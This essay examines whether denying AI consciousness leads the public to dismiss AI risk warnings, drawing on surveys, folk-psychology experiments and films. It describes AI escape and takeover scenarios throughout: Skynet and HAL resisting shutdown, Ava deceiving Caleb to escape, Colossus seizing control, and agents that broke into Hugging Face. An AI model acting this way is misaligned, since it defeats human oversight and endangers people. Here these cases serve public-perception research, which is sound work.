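Surveys give different impressions of how readily the public attributes consciousness to AI. In a widely cited 2023 survey of 300 US adults by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) ran under the headline that most people say yes, and quoted Colombatto as saying that the results "demonstrate the power of language". If two-thirds of the public really thought ChatGPT was conscious, people would seem to have a very strong habit of inferring consciousness from clever conversation. But in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public put the chance that any existing AI system had subjective experience at 5%, and the median AI researcher put it at 1%.

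Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious ...". Their two-thirds includes everyone who chose a number above 1, so an answer of 2 counts as granting ChatGPT some consciousness. When Colombatto, Birch and Fleming used the same scale in 2024, 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. Dreksler and colleagues could also have reported a majority by this rule, because at least half of the people who answered their question gave a probability of 5% or more.

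The scales also differ slightly in meaning. A person who gives ChatGPT a 6 may think it is probably not conscious, or may be sure it is conscious but only faintly, as an insect might be. A person who gives a 5% probability can only mean that they doubt it is conscious.

The wording also mattered. Dreksler and colleagues explained subjective experience with examples that included pleasure and pain, which people are especially reluctant to attribute to machines. Before that explanation, 18% of their respondents thought that AI already had experiences that feel like something from a single point of view, but only 6% thought that it could already have states such as pleasure or suffering. The samples also differed in size and date. The share of people who gave ChatGPT more than the minimum rating fell by ten percentage points between 2023 and 2024, even though the scale stayed the same. The quiz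 in the 2024 study probably doesn't explain the fall, since people who took it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher ratings than the others.

Counting every answer above the minimum sets a very low bar for attributing consciousness. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, mentions a study in which a majority of users attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. Fewer people attribute sentience to AI when researchers ask them directly. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. Later writers have nonetheless made the original finding sound stronger. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites it as showing that most participants claimed ChatGPT "was conscious", though its author then asks what state of mind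 such an answer expresses.

The lower figures fit poorly with the proposed explanation. They suggest that most people had talked to ChatGPT, or heard about it, without concluding that it was probably conscious. An expert who told them it wasn't conscious would have been repeating what they already believed. If any of them were worried about AI at the time, they were worried about a machine they thought was unconscious.

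### What makes a chatbot seem conscious

People might still treat intelligence as a partial sign of consciousness. If so, a chatbot should seem most conscious when it writes its cleverest passages. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*. They scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, for eight features, including knowledge, logical reasoning, fluency, emotion and self-reflection. Then 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, and the researchers worked out which features predicted each person's ratings.

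For 82 of the 123 people, the features predicted the ratings better than chance. Claude tended to seem more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed emotions. Self-reflection reliably affected 39 people's ratings, and emotion affected 35 people's. Knowledge also reliably affected 39 people's ratings, but it mostly lowered them, perhaps because factual answers reminded readers of an encyclopaedia.

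Kang and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that intelligence and consciousness are independent dimensions in how people judge AI. Reflecting on one's own thinking takes intelligence, and knowing facts is only a small part of intelligence. A passage of conversation also can't show a system carrying out a long plan, which is the kind of ability that warnings about AI risk concern.

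The averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *AI models as consciousness attributors* that the same feature raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. The researchers sorted the 82 participants into seven groups, and fluent language counted against consciousness in one group and in favour of it in another. The sample was also unusual in that nearly everyone was under 50 and had a university degree. After rating the 99 passages, 46% of the participants rated the likelihood that Claude was conscious at 4 or 5 out of 5, far above anything in the American surveys.

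Participants who knew more about language models, or used them more, gave higher answers to that last question, and Colombatto and Fleming had found the same for people who used ChatGPT often. Seeing more of what AI can do may make it seem more conscious, or people who sense a mind in a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more.

American ratings of ChatGPT show a pattern similar to the Korean study's. In the data from Colombatto and colleagues, people's ratings of ChatGPT's experience predicted their ratings of its consciousness nearly as well alone as together with their ratings of its intelligence. Intelligence ratings alone predicted consciousness ratings far worse. Part of this is true by definition, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT feels fear must think it is conscious. Intelligence ratings were still weakly related to consciousness ratings after the researchers took experience into account.

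Chiarella and colleagues give intelligence a bigger role, proposing that people judge whether something is conscious by its language, reasoning and self-reflection. This would lead people to overestimate consciousness in chatbots, which show these abilities, and to underestimate it in animals that lack them, even when there is good evidence that the animals feel something. Fish, for example, learn to avoid harm and trade off one need against another, yet in surveys people are much less willing to attribute consciousness to fish than to mammals.

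The claim about chatbots is doubtful. It relies partly on the finding that most Americans grant ChatGPT some consciousness, but when Ladak and colleagues had people rate machines and animals on the same scale, they rated every AI below an ant for experience, even though ants can't hold a conversation. Intelligence doesn't fully explain how people see animals, either. Chiarella and colleagues note that people recognise dogs as sentient far more readily than pigs, although the evidence about the two animals' feelings and social abilities is comparable.

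Having a body also seems to matter. An article in Scientific American describes experiments in which people were more willing to ascribe feelings to a creature with a human-looking body, whether it had a brain or a computer processor inside. A chatbot uses language but has no body, which may be why people can find it unsettling during a conversation and still rate it close to a rock on a scale.

### Tasks that seem to need a conscious mind

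The consciousness-based dismissal requires a more specific belief, that an AI without consciousness could not do the things the warnings describe. Dreksler and colleagues came closest to asking about this. They listed 13 tasks and asked which ones an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. About half of each sample answered. The table gives the percentage who said each task requires subjective experience.

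| Task | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68 | 43 |
| Act as a fair judge | 61 | 33 |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 56 | 34 |
| Make a film that deeply moves the respondent | 51 | 30 |
| Compose music that evokes specific complex emotions | 46 | 27 |
| Act as a teacher | 38 | 23 |
| Help run a political campaign | 33 | 20 |
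| Develop an important new scientific theory | 31 | 25 |
| Chat online without being recognised as an AI | 31 | 21 |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27 | 19 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 26 | 16 |
| Compose a top 40 song | 24 | 13 |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20 | 10 |

The creative tasks come in pairs, with success defined by sales in one and by moving an audience in the other. Only 26% of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to write a bestseller, but 56% thought it would need it to write a book that makes readers empathise with its characters. Songs and films show the same gap. Writing either kind of book takes a lot of intelligence, so people were responding to whether the task involved moving someone, not just to how much intelligence it needed.

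Some of the high figures may also reflect views about what people deserve. A respondent might believe that a machine could choose the same words as the best human therapist, yet still feel that a patient ought to have someone who knows what grief is like. Respondents might feel the same way about a defendant and a judge. If so, even the 68% and 61% overstate how many people think a machine without feelings would lack the ability.

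People tie intelligence to consciousness least for abilities that confer power, such as gathering resources and persuading people. Getting rich comes last in the table. The figure is 31% for passing as human in an online chat and 33% for running a campaign, which the survey described as devising and carrying out strategies to win votes and sway opinion. The campaign item comes closest to testing Davies's guess that people associate complicated plans with conscious thought, and 61% of the public said an AI could run a campaign without any subjective experience.

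The table is limited evidence because none of its 13 tasks involves breaking into a computer network or resisting being switched off. The answers also date from May 2024, before AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the figure for scientific theories could well be different now. A more general question in the same survey gave more support to the idea that people tie intelligence to consciousness. When Dreksler and colleagues asked some of the respondents what agency requires, 45% of the public included subjective experience, compared with 27% of the researchers. People may be more willing to say that agency in general requires an inner life than that a particular task does.

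Dreksler and colleagues asked another group what consciousness requires. Among the public, 88% chose self-awareness and 87% chose perceiving and being aware of the world, but only 51% chose subjective experience. A philosopher who says that AI is not conscious usually means that it feels nothing. Many listeners may think the philosopher means that it is unaware of its surroundings, which would make it much easier to outwit. The dismissal could then reassure even people who don't think planning requires feeling, because they understood "conscious" differently. No one seems to have tested whether listeners reason this way. In the same group, 53% said that consciousness requires intelligence, but that belief doesn't support the dismissal, because it allows for things that are intelligent but not conscious.

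Only a minority of the public therefore seems to tie intelligence to consciousness. For each of the abilities that would give an AI power over people, between a fifth and a third of the public thought that subjective experience was necessary. An expert's denial that AI is conscious would give those people a reason to think that it can't do such things. Most of the others would need a different reason to feel safe. They might, for example, accept that an unconscious machine could be very capable but doubt that it would turn on anyone. That would fit with another result, that 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

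## Whether people think a dangerous motive needs consciousness

Someone who accepts that an unconscious machine could be very capable may still doubt that it would turn against people, because that seems to require a motive. How reassuring they find the claim that AI is not conscious depends on how they think consciousness and danger are related. They could hold at least three different beliefs about this, and people rarely say which one they hold.

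| Belief | What follows if AI is not conscious |
|---|---|
| A conscious AI would be more dangerous than an unconscious one | AI is less dangerous than it might have been, but it may still be very dangerous |
| Only a conscious AI could be dangerous of its own accord | AI is no danger of its own accord, though people could misuse it |
| Only a conscious AI could want anything | AI wants nothing, so it is no danger of its own accord if that kind of danger has to come from a want |

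The dismissal requires believing that only a conscious AI could be dangerous, or that only a conscious AI could want anything. Believing that a conscious AI would be more dangerous isn't enough, because an unconscious one could still be dangerous enough to worry about. Even the belief that only a conscious AI could want anything isn't quite enough by itself, because people who fear viruses already accept that something can kill them without wanting to.

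On this topic, Dreksler and colleagues asked only whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. This was one of 14 statements about AI with subjective experience, of which each respondent saw seven. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of AI researchers.

These answers show that many people think consciousness would add to the danger, but not that anyone thinks an unconscious AI would be safe. A respondent who thought unconscious AI was harmless would have agreed with the statement, but so would one who expected unconscious AI to wipe out humanity and conscious AI to do it sooner. Nobody seems to have asked the public directly whether an AI without consciousness could be dangerous of its own accord.

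The survey also doesn't show why people agreed. They may have imagined an AI that resents how people treat it, or one that is harder to predict. Some may simply have found the idea creepy, a reaction Gray and Wegner (2012) studied in *Feeling robots and human zombies*. In one of their experiments, as described in Innovation Toronto's *Why androids are scary*, 45 people from subway stations and campus dining halls in Massachusetts were given a questionnaire about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". Some read that it was ordinary but very powerful, others that it could plan, and others that it could feel. The computer that could feel unnerved people most, even though it looked nothing like a person.

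Gray and Wegner also found that people were uneasy about a human being who could not feel. People may therefore be unnerved when something's capacity to feel differs from what they expect. Most people expect machines to lack feelings, so denying that AI is conscious could make it seem ordinary again. But the supercomputer experiment was small, with about 15 people reading each description, and people can be unnerved by something without expecting it to do harm.

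### Doing something intentionally

Searle thought it unrealistic that computers would *intentionally* set out to kill people. If the everyday meaning of "intentionally" includes being aware of what one is doing, many readers could agree with him without having heard of his Chinese Room argument.

In a 1997 study, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) summarises the results. The answers reliably mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to act, and awareness of acting. People also required skill when they judged particular cases. They said that a man had intentionally flipped a penny to land on heads only if there was good evidence that he had learned how to do it.

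In another of their studies, people agreed closely about which of 20 described behaviours were intentional, and giving them a definition made no difference. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports finding the same pattern when repeating the study with 46 people and then with 817. These results are good evidence that people share a concept of acting intentionally, but the repeat studies did not retest whether that concept includes awareness.

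Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, found that people tended to call an action intentional even when they thought the person was unaware of doing it. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, is practising basketball alone in a gym. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning knocks out the power and thunder drowns out every other sound. The ball goes in, but Andy doesn't know it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average rating of 5.1 to the statement that Andy intentionally sank the shot and 2.7 to the statement that he was aware of sinking it. In another story, Suzy locks her front door without noticing because she is thinking about her day. The average ratings were 5.2 for locking it intentionally and 2.9 for being aware of it.

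People mention awareness when they define acting intentionally, but often do without it when they judge cases. Neither finding transfers easily to machines. Andy and Suzy are conscious people with plans of their own, and Andy knew he was trying to score. Someone who says that Suzy locked her door intentionally may still doubt that something that has never been aware of anything could act intentionally. Awareness of one's own actions is also different from subjective experience. A satnav tracks the car's position and detects wrong turns, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything.

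People also call some effects intentional even when nobody was aiming at them. The 1997 work had suggested that an effect counts as intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about, a conclusion Knobe later called "too hasty". Vekony and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Lanteri in which a chief executive launches a product without knowing how it will affect the environment, and says he doesn't care. When the product turned out to pollute, 58% of respondents said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 7% said he had helped it intentionally when the product turned out to be beneficial.

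Like this executive, Bostrom's paper-clip machine does terrible harm as a by-product of something else. People may well describe such harm as intentional and then look for the mind that intended it, although Bostrom does not mention one in his warning.

### A company that wants and a robot that believes

The dismissal would get more support if people thought that wanting required consciousness. In 2008, Knobe and the philosopher Jesse Prinz published experiments on what people will say about a company, which can act but few people think has feelings. They asked people to rate sentences about the fictional Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery repeated the experiment with 51 students in Pittsburgh in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. The table gives average ratings for some of the sentences.

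| Acme Corporation... | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| is experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |

In another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments, the statement that Acme regretted its decision scored 6.1, while the statement that it was *feeling* regret scored 2.8. They concluded that ordinary people have a concept of subjective experience and withhold it from companies because of what companies are made of.

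Sytsma and Machery dispute this explanation. People may think a company lacks joy because it can't smile, laugh or wag its tail. To show how much behaviour matters, they had another group of students rate sentences about actions. The students found it natural to say that Acme was suing a competitor (6.2), but not that it was eating a burrito with hot sauce (1.2).

This dispute over why people deny that companies have feelings doesn't affect the result that matters for the dismissal, which is that people find it natural to say that a company wants or intends something. That result held up in the repeat experiment. Adam Arico and his colleagues asked whether people take similar sentences, such as one about corporations wanting tax cuts, to be literally true or only figuratively true, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. People leaned towards literally.

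Robots are a closer stand-in for AI than companies, which are full of people who want things. The philosopher Bryce Huebner had people read about a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor inside, and rate on a five-point scale whether this character believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether he felt pain. Belief ratings did not differ reliably between the four characters, although the difference between the ordinary human and the robot with a processor was close to reliable. The ordinary human got higher pain ratings than the other three. Of the 25 people who rated the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain and eight disagreed. A second experiment asked about an emotion instead of pain, and belief ratings were again about the same for all four characters.

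People will grant a robot a belief about arithmetic while doubting that it feels anything. But a belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is harmless, and Huebner did not ask whether the robot could want something. People go a little further when they talk about chatbots. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, they describe language models as deciding and wanting things even when they know that the models have no inner life. This suggests that few people strictly hold that whatever wants something must be conscious. It doesn't show whether they would expect a chatbot to act on such a want against its makers' wishes.

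### Tools and free agents

People can say that a machine wants something and still regard it as a tool. A dishwasher does what its makers designed it to do, and if it floods the kitchen, the owner suspects a worn seal. Someone who sees AI this way will think it can do only what somebody programmed it to do, and will expect danger to come from people who misuse it or from faults that engineers can repair. On this view, an AI would have to become something other than a machine before it could escape control, and becoming conscious seems the obvious way to do that. VanRullen calls the intuition that only conscious beings are free "possibly misguided" and says there is little scientific data on the question.

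The intuition treats whether something can feel and whether it follows instructions as the same question. A horse can feel, but it usually pulls the cart where the driver wants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had told them to do, whether or not they felt anything. Developers also don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They train the model, then run tests to find out what it does.

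Experiments can check whether people confuse the two differences. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) first asked 100 US adults which abilities they associated with sentience. Participants emphasised emotions, pain and pleasure, but also included free will and human-like intelligence. So for at least some of them, calling an AI sentient implies that it has free will.

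Pauketat and colleagues then ran four experiments with 2,702 other US adults, who read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the first experiment, about half of the 254 participants read that Corion acted independently. It switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The others read that Corion could do none of this. Everyone then rated how harmful robots and AI in general might be, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who read about the independent Corion rated them about half a point more harmful.

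In the second experiment, with 256 people, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze or felt nothing. The version with feelings also raised ratings of AI's harmfulness by about half a point. It had a much larger effect on how independent Corion seemed. People rated Corion's ability to do things such as control itself and decide its own goals about 37 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, though the description covered only sensing, feeling and processing information. People inferred from Corion's feelings that it was independent, which is an example of the tool intuition.

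The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described both Corion's independence and its feelings, in all four combinations. Independence again raised ratings of harm, but feelings no longer made any difference. The most likely explanation is that people in the second experiment worried about feelings because they took them as a sign of independence, and didn't need that sign once they were told whether Corion acted independently. Pauketat and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the last experiment supports this. They also mention that the results might differ because the third experiment came after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed.

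The combined experiments also come close to testing whether people think only a conscious AI could be dangerous. Someone who believes this should worry about Corion's independence only if Corion has feelings. But Pauketat and colleagues found that independence had a similar effect on worry whether or not Corion felt anything. People who read that Corion felt nothing also readily accepted that it set its own goals, although they were partly repeating what the description had told them.

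But independence had a very small effect on worry, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in the largest experiment. It is hard to tell whether such a small effect depends on anything else. The questions also asked about harm from AI in general, so someone worried about lost jobs could have given a high rating. No one read about an AI that escaped human control. In these stories, Corion is an office worker whose boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

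Pauketat and colleagues also cite research in which people were more scared of an AI that could both think and feel than of an AI that could only think or only feel, which suggests that feelings add to people's fear. This is consistent with the 59% who thought conscious AI would be more dangerous. But both findings are comparisons, so people may still fear a machine that only thinks.

In the second experiment, participants who read that Corion felt nothing were in roughly the position of someone who hears an expert deny that AI is conscious. They rated Corion as less independent, and AI as less harmful, than participants who read that Corion had feelings. Every participant read one description or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the denial calmed people or reading about feelings alarmed them. Still, it gives some support to a weak form of the explanation's second link. People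 seem to use consciousness as a clue to whether a machine will act independently, and they disregard it when they have better information.

People who warn about loss of control say that an AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. In the experiments, participants had no reason to doubt that Corion chose its own goals, because the researchers had made Corion up. A newspaper reader has to decide whether to believe the warning. If the reader is unsure and an expert then says that AI has no mind, the reader may take this as evidence that AI can't have goals of its own, and dismiss the warning.

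## Films and novels in which the machine wakes up

People who take consciousness as a sign that a machine will act on its own may have learned this from films. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains how the war between people and machines will start. Congress funds Skynet, a computer system that takes over strategic defence and goes online on 4 August 1997. It learns very fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

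In these stories, people build a useful machine, the machine becomes aware of itself, it starts to want something (usually to survive or to be free), and it turns on them. The third link of the proposed explanation is that audiences have seen this plot so often that they think the danger begins when the machine wakes up.

The plot is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* In the play, a factory makes artificial workers called robots, and its physiologist alters some of them because Helena, the general manager's wife, wants them to have souls. The robots realise that they are superior to people, come to hate them, and kill everyone except one man. The firm's business manager doubts that the alterations caused the revolt. He works out that only a tiny fraction of the robots were altered, and he blames the customers for ordering so many robots.

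A machine that wakes up doesn't always revolt. In *Short Circuit* (1986), lightning brings a military robot called Number 5 to life. It refuses to let its makers take it apart and runs away, but it also makes friends and decides that killing is wrong, which leaves it less dangerous than it was before it woke up.

*Ex Machina* is harder to classify. A technology billionaire invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test a robot named Ava. ABC News' *AI might be watching you*, a 2026 viewing guide, describes this as a test of whether Ava has "achieved true human consciousness". The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report, describes it as a test of human-like intelligence. Late in the film the billionaire admits that he was really testing whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape. She escapes by planning and by persuading Caleb to help, then leaves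 him locked in the house. A viewer can follow all of this without deciding whether she feels anything.

Surprisingly, in the first *Terminator* film (1984), the soldier from the future, Kyle Reese, never mentions self-awareness when he explains the war to Sarah Connor. In an April 1983 draft of the script, hosted on the site Movie script stuff, he says the defence computer "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. The finished film keeps this speech almost unchanged. "Got smart" describes a gain in capability. The sequel introduced the awakening seven years later. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a newly self-aware Skynet uses a virus to trick the military into giving it autonomy, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film. People now associate the awakening with the whole series. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*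 (2019) uses *Terminator* as the model for stories in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity.

### Why writers like an awakening

A computer that follows its instructions too literally makes a poor villain. The writer needs a motive for its attack and a turning point in the story, and an awakening provides both in a few seconds. Audiences also understand it immediately because everyone knows what it is like to want to stay alive, whereas it takes a page of argument to explain why a paper-clip machine would resist being switched off.

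The Royal Society's report adds some other reasons. It summarizes discussions at four workshops that the society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 researchers, writers, officials and others. It is not a systematic review. Stories benefit from conflict, and films need physical bodies on screen, so intelligent machines tend to become characters that human actors can play. Viewers of the television series *Westworld* identify easily with its robots because they are watching people express human emotions. Money is also a factor, and the report quotes Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complaining that studios approve films on the basis of past films.

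Writers seem to have good reason for giving machines an inner life. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* describes the Entity, the AI villain of the latest *Mission: Impossible*, as uninteresting because it has a master plan and very little else. The same criticism would probably apply to Bostrom's paper-clip machine.

### Danger without an awakening

Still, writers have made machines frightening without waking them up. In *WarGames* (1983), the US military gives a computer control of its missile launches because some officers in a drill refused to turn their keys. A teenager breaks into the computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and asks to play a nuclear war game. The computer plays to win, continues after he disconnects, and starts searching for the real launch codes. It has a voice and it learns, so some viewers may credit it with a mind, but the plot doesn't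 require it to have one. The computer stops because it plays out every strategy and finds that none of them wins.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to the modern warnings. The United States gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer it has sealed inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until they get it back. Colossus then takes over the world, which is an effective way to carry out its task of preventing war. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they take away anything people could hurt themselves with and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy.

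The film *I, Robot* (2004) has one machine without feelings and one with them. VIKI, the central computer, concludes from its rules that it must use force to protect people from themselves. Sonny, a robot that dreams and gets angry, helps the hero destroy VIKI. Anyone who learned about AI only from this film would have reason to find a machine with feelings reassuring.

The oldest story of this kind is Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Disney adapted in *Fantasia*. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the word that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves fetch water, though they bear him no grudge. In other stories the machines don't attack at all. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) names E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) and the film *WALL-E* as dystopias about the loss of human agency. Forster's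 characters depend on a worldwide machine for everything, and the disaster comes when it breaks down.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), could belong to either group. HAL reports a fault that turns out not to exist, reads the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. The film has no awakening scene. HAL already refers to itself as a conscious entity early on, and an astronaut tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has feelings but that nobody can say whether it really has them.

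Two scenes near the end support opposite readings of why HAL kills. HAL tells the surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, which is how a system protecting its goal would reason. But when Bowman disconnects it, HAL says that it is afraid, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains that HAL takes disconnection for death because it has never slept. The computer scientist Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, preferred the first reading. He attributed the killings to a calculation of consequences and pointed out that HAL had a fixed goal unknown to the crew. On either reading, HAL was as conscious when it played chess with the crew as when it killed them, so something else must have changed. The most likely candidates are its secret orders and the threat to switch it off.

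### How common each plot is

*Classification Schemas* says that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* theme, but gives no count. Several people have counted AI films in other ways.

For a 2024 book, Nadine Hammele analysed Western feature films about AI from the 1970s to the 2010s, leaving out cyborgs and alien robots. According to Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Hammele found 29 films in which AI threatens society or individuals, 21 in which a good AI needs to escape from people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it, and 20 about love, family or friendship with an AI. The machine's inner life presumably matters most in the escape films, since the audience has to care what happens to it. If so, filmgoers have seen many conscious machines that needed rescuing.

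Stat Significant covered far more films, in less detail. It trained a model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, and it has been the villain about half the time for seventy years.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, ran text-analysis software on the synopses of 113 films and identified four types of AI, based on whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it is for or against humanity. Colossus would fit their "institutional" type, a system against humanity.

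None of these counts records whether the machine wakes up before it becomes dangerous, so the awakening plot could be standard, or a few very famous films could have made it seem so. However, at a Royal Society workshop, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which the recurring motif in films about AI was control, or the loss of it. Members of the public also worried about control when the society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. Someone who had learned from films to associate AI with loss of control would be well prepared to understand a warning about it.

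### How a story could change what people believe

The simplest way films and novels influence views of AI risk is through memory. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and for decades the only examples of an AI escaping control were fictional. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, when asked for their impressions of AI, described watching science-fiction films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 American survey in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

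Fiction can also persuade people by absorbing them in the story. A viewer who is worried about Sarah Connor isn't checking the film's assumptions about computers. In a 2000 experiment, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the closer their beliefs were to the story's, and labelling the story fact or fiction made little difference. Still, people who are easily absorbed may differ in other ways that explain this result.

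A story probably has most influence on people who haven't yet made up their minds. In *The As-If Machine (2026)*, researchers used AI to write what-if stories connecting a distant policy risk to each participant's own life. Compared with an ordinary story, these moved attitudes on protecting satellites from hackers by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally differ), but moved attitudes on science funding less than a third as much. One possible reason is that people already had settled views on science funding, since political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes on it as on protecting satellites. Most people have probably thought as little about AI takeover as about satellites. However, the stories in the study were tailored to each person, so the result may not apply to a film like *Terminator 2*, which is the same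 for everyone.

Long exposure is the hardest of these to test. Films might build up an impression over thirty years that no single film could create, but nearly everyone has seen some of them, and the few who haven't probably differ from the rest in age and taste. Comparing countries might help. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the press release for the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese comics. Someone who grew up with Doraemon has less reason to connect a machine's inner life with danger. So if films explain the dismissal's appeal, it should be less persuasive in Japan, but nobody seems to have checked.

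Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who worked on the Leverhulme Centre's side of the project, also surveyed the British public with Kate Coughlan for *Scary Robots*. They asked how far people accept eight common utopian and dystopian narratives about AI, and most of these made people more concerned than excited. The fears on Cave and Dihal's list are that AI will make people less human, make them obsolete, alienate them from one another, or enslave or destroy them. So the public knows the revolt plot and is worried by it, but the list doesn't show whether people think the machines have to wake up first.

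### "That's just a film"

Films can also weaken a warning by making it sound like fiction, whatever the audience believes about machine consciousness. In his lecture, Wilks called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to a technical or philosophical study. He suggested that a writer without hands-on experience of AI might be no better a prophet than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne, who were "often wrong, though sometimes right". He compared the paper-clip machine to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and found neither plausible as a forecast. Wilks had other objections that didn't depend on whether machines can feel either, for example that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed when people change theirs.

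In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Independent* that used the release of the film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They anticipated that readers might dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and told them this would be a mistake. The film drew attention to their warning but also gave readers a reason to dismiss it.

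Vice President Vance has said that AI won't become Skynet. He may be thinking of a machine that wakes up, or he may only mean that *The Terminator* is a film. Remarks like his show that fiction affects how people talk about AI risk. But the proposed explanation depends on the awakening being the part that matters, and the remarks are weak evidence for that.

### Taking the awakening out of the plot

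The awakening matters more when an expert says that AI will never wake up. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it launches the missiles. None of this would happen without the awakening, so for someone whose picture of AI danger comes from this film, the expert has ruled out the war. The same claim would not remove the danger in *WarGames* or "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where it does not depend on the computer or the brooms becoming self-aware.

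Many people are also ready to believe that machines won't wake up. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a survey in which 24% thought AI sentience impossible and another 38% were unsure. Film writers sometimes write as though sentience were what could go wrong. The ABC guide's author explains that with TARS, the joking robot in *Interstellar*, "uncontrolled sentience is not an issue".

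*Terminator 2* contains most of the loss-of-control argument. People trust a system with weapons, it improves faster than they expected, they try to switch it off, and it stops them. A defence computer that felt nothing would have the same reason to stop them as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. "Self-aware" could mean only that Skynet's model of the world now includes Skynet, which would be useful to any planner, but viewers are unlikely to read it that way. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thinks consciousness requires self-awareness, so an expert who says that AI isn't conscious will sound to many people as if they are ruling out Skynet.

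Scientists may unintentionally encourage audiences to dismiss AI risk along with the films. The Royal Society's report suggests that researchers open a conversation with well-known AI stories, then explain why they are implausible before describing the real research. That is sensible advice for a talk about medical imaging. In a talk about AI risk, however, the obvious thing to correct is the idea that the machine wakes up, and listeners who know the danger only from films could easily conclude that the warning is implausible too.

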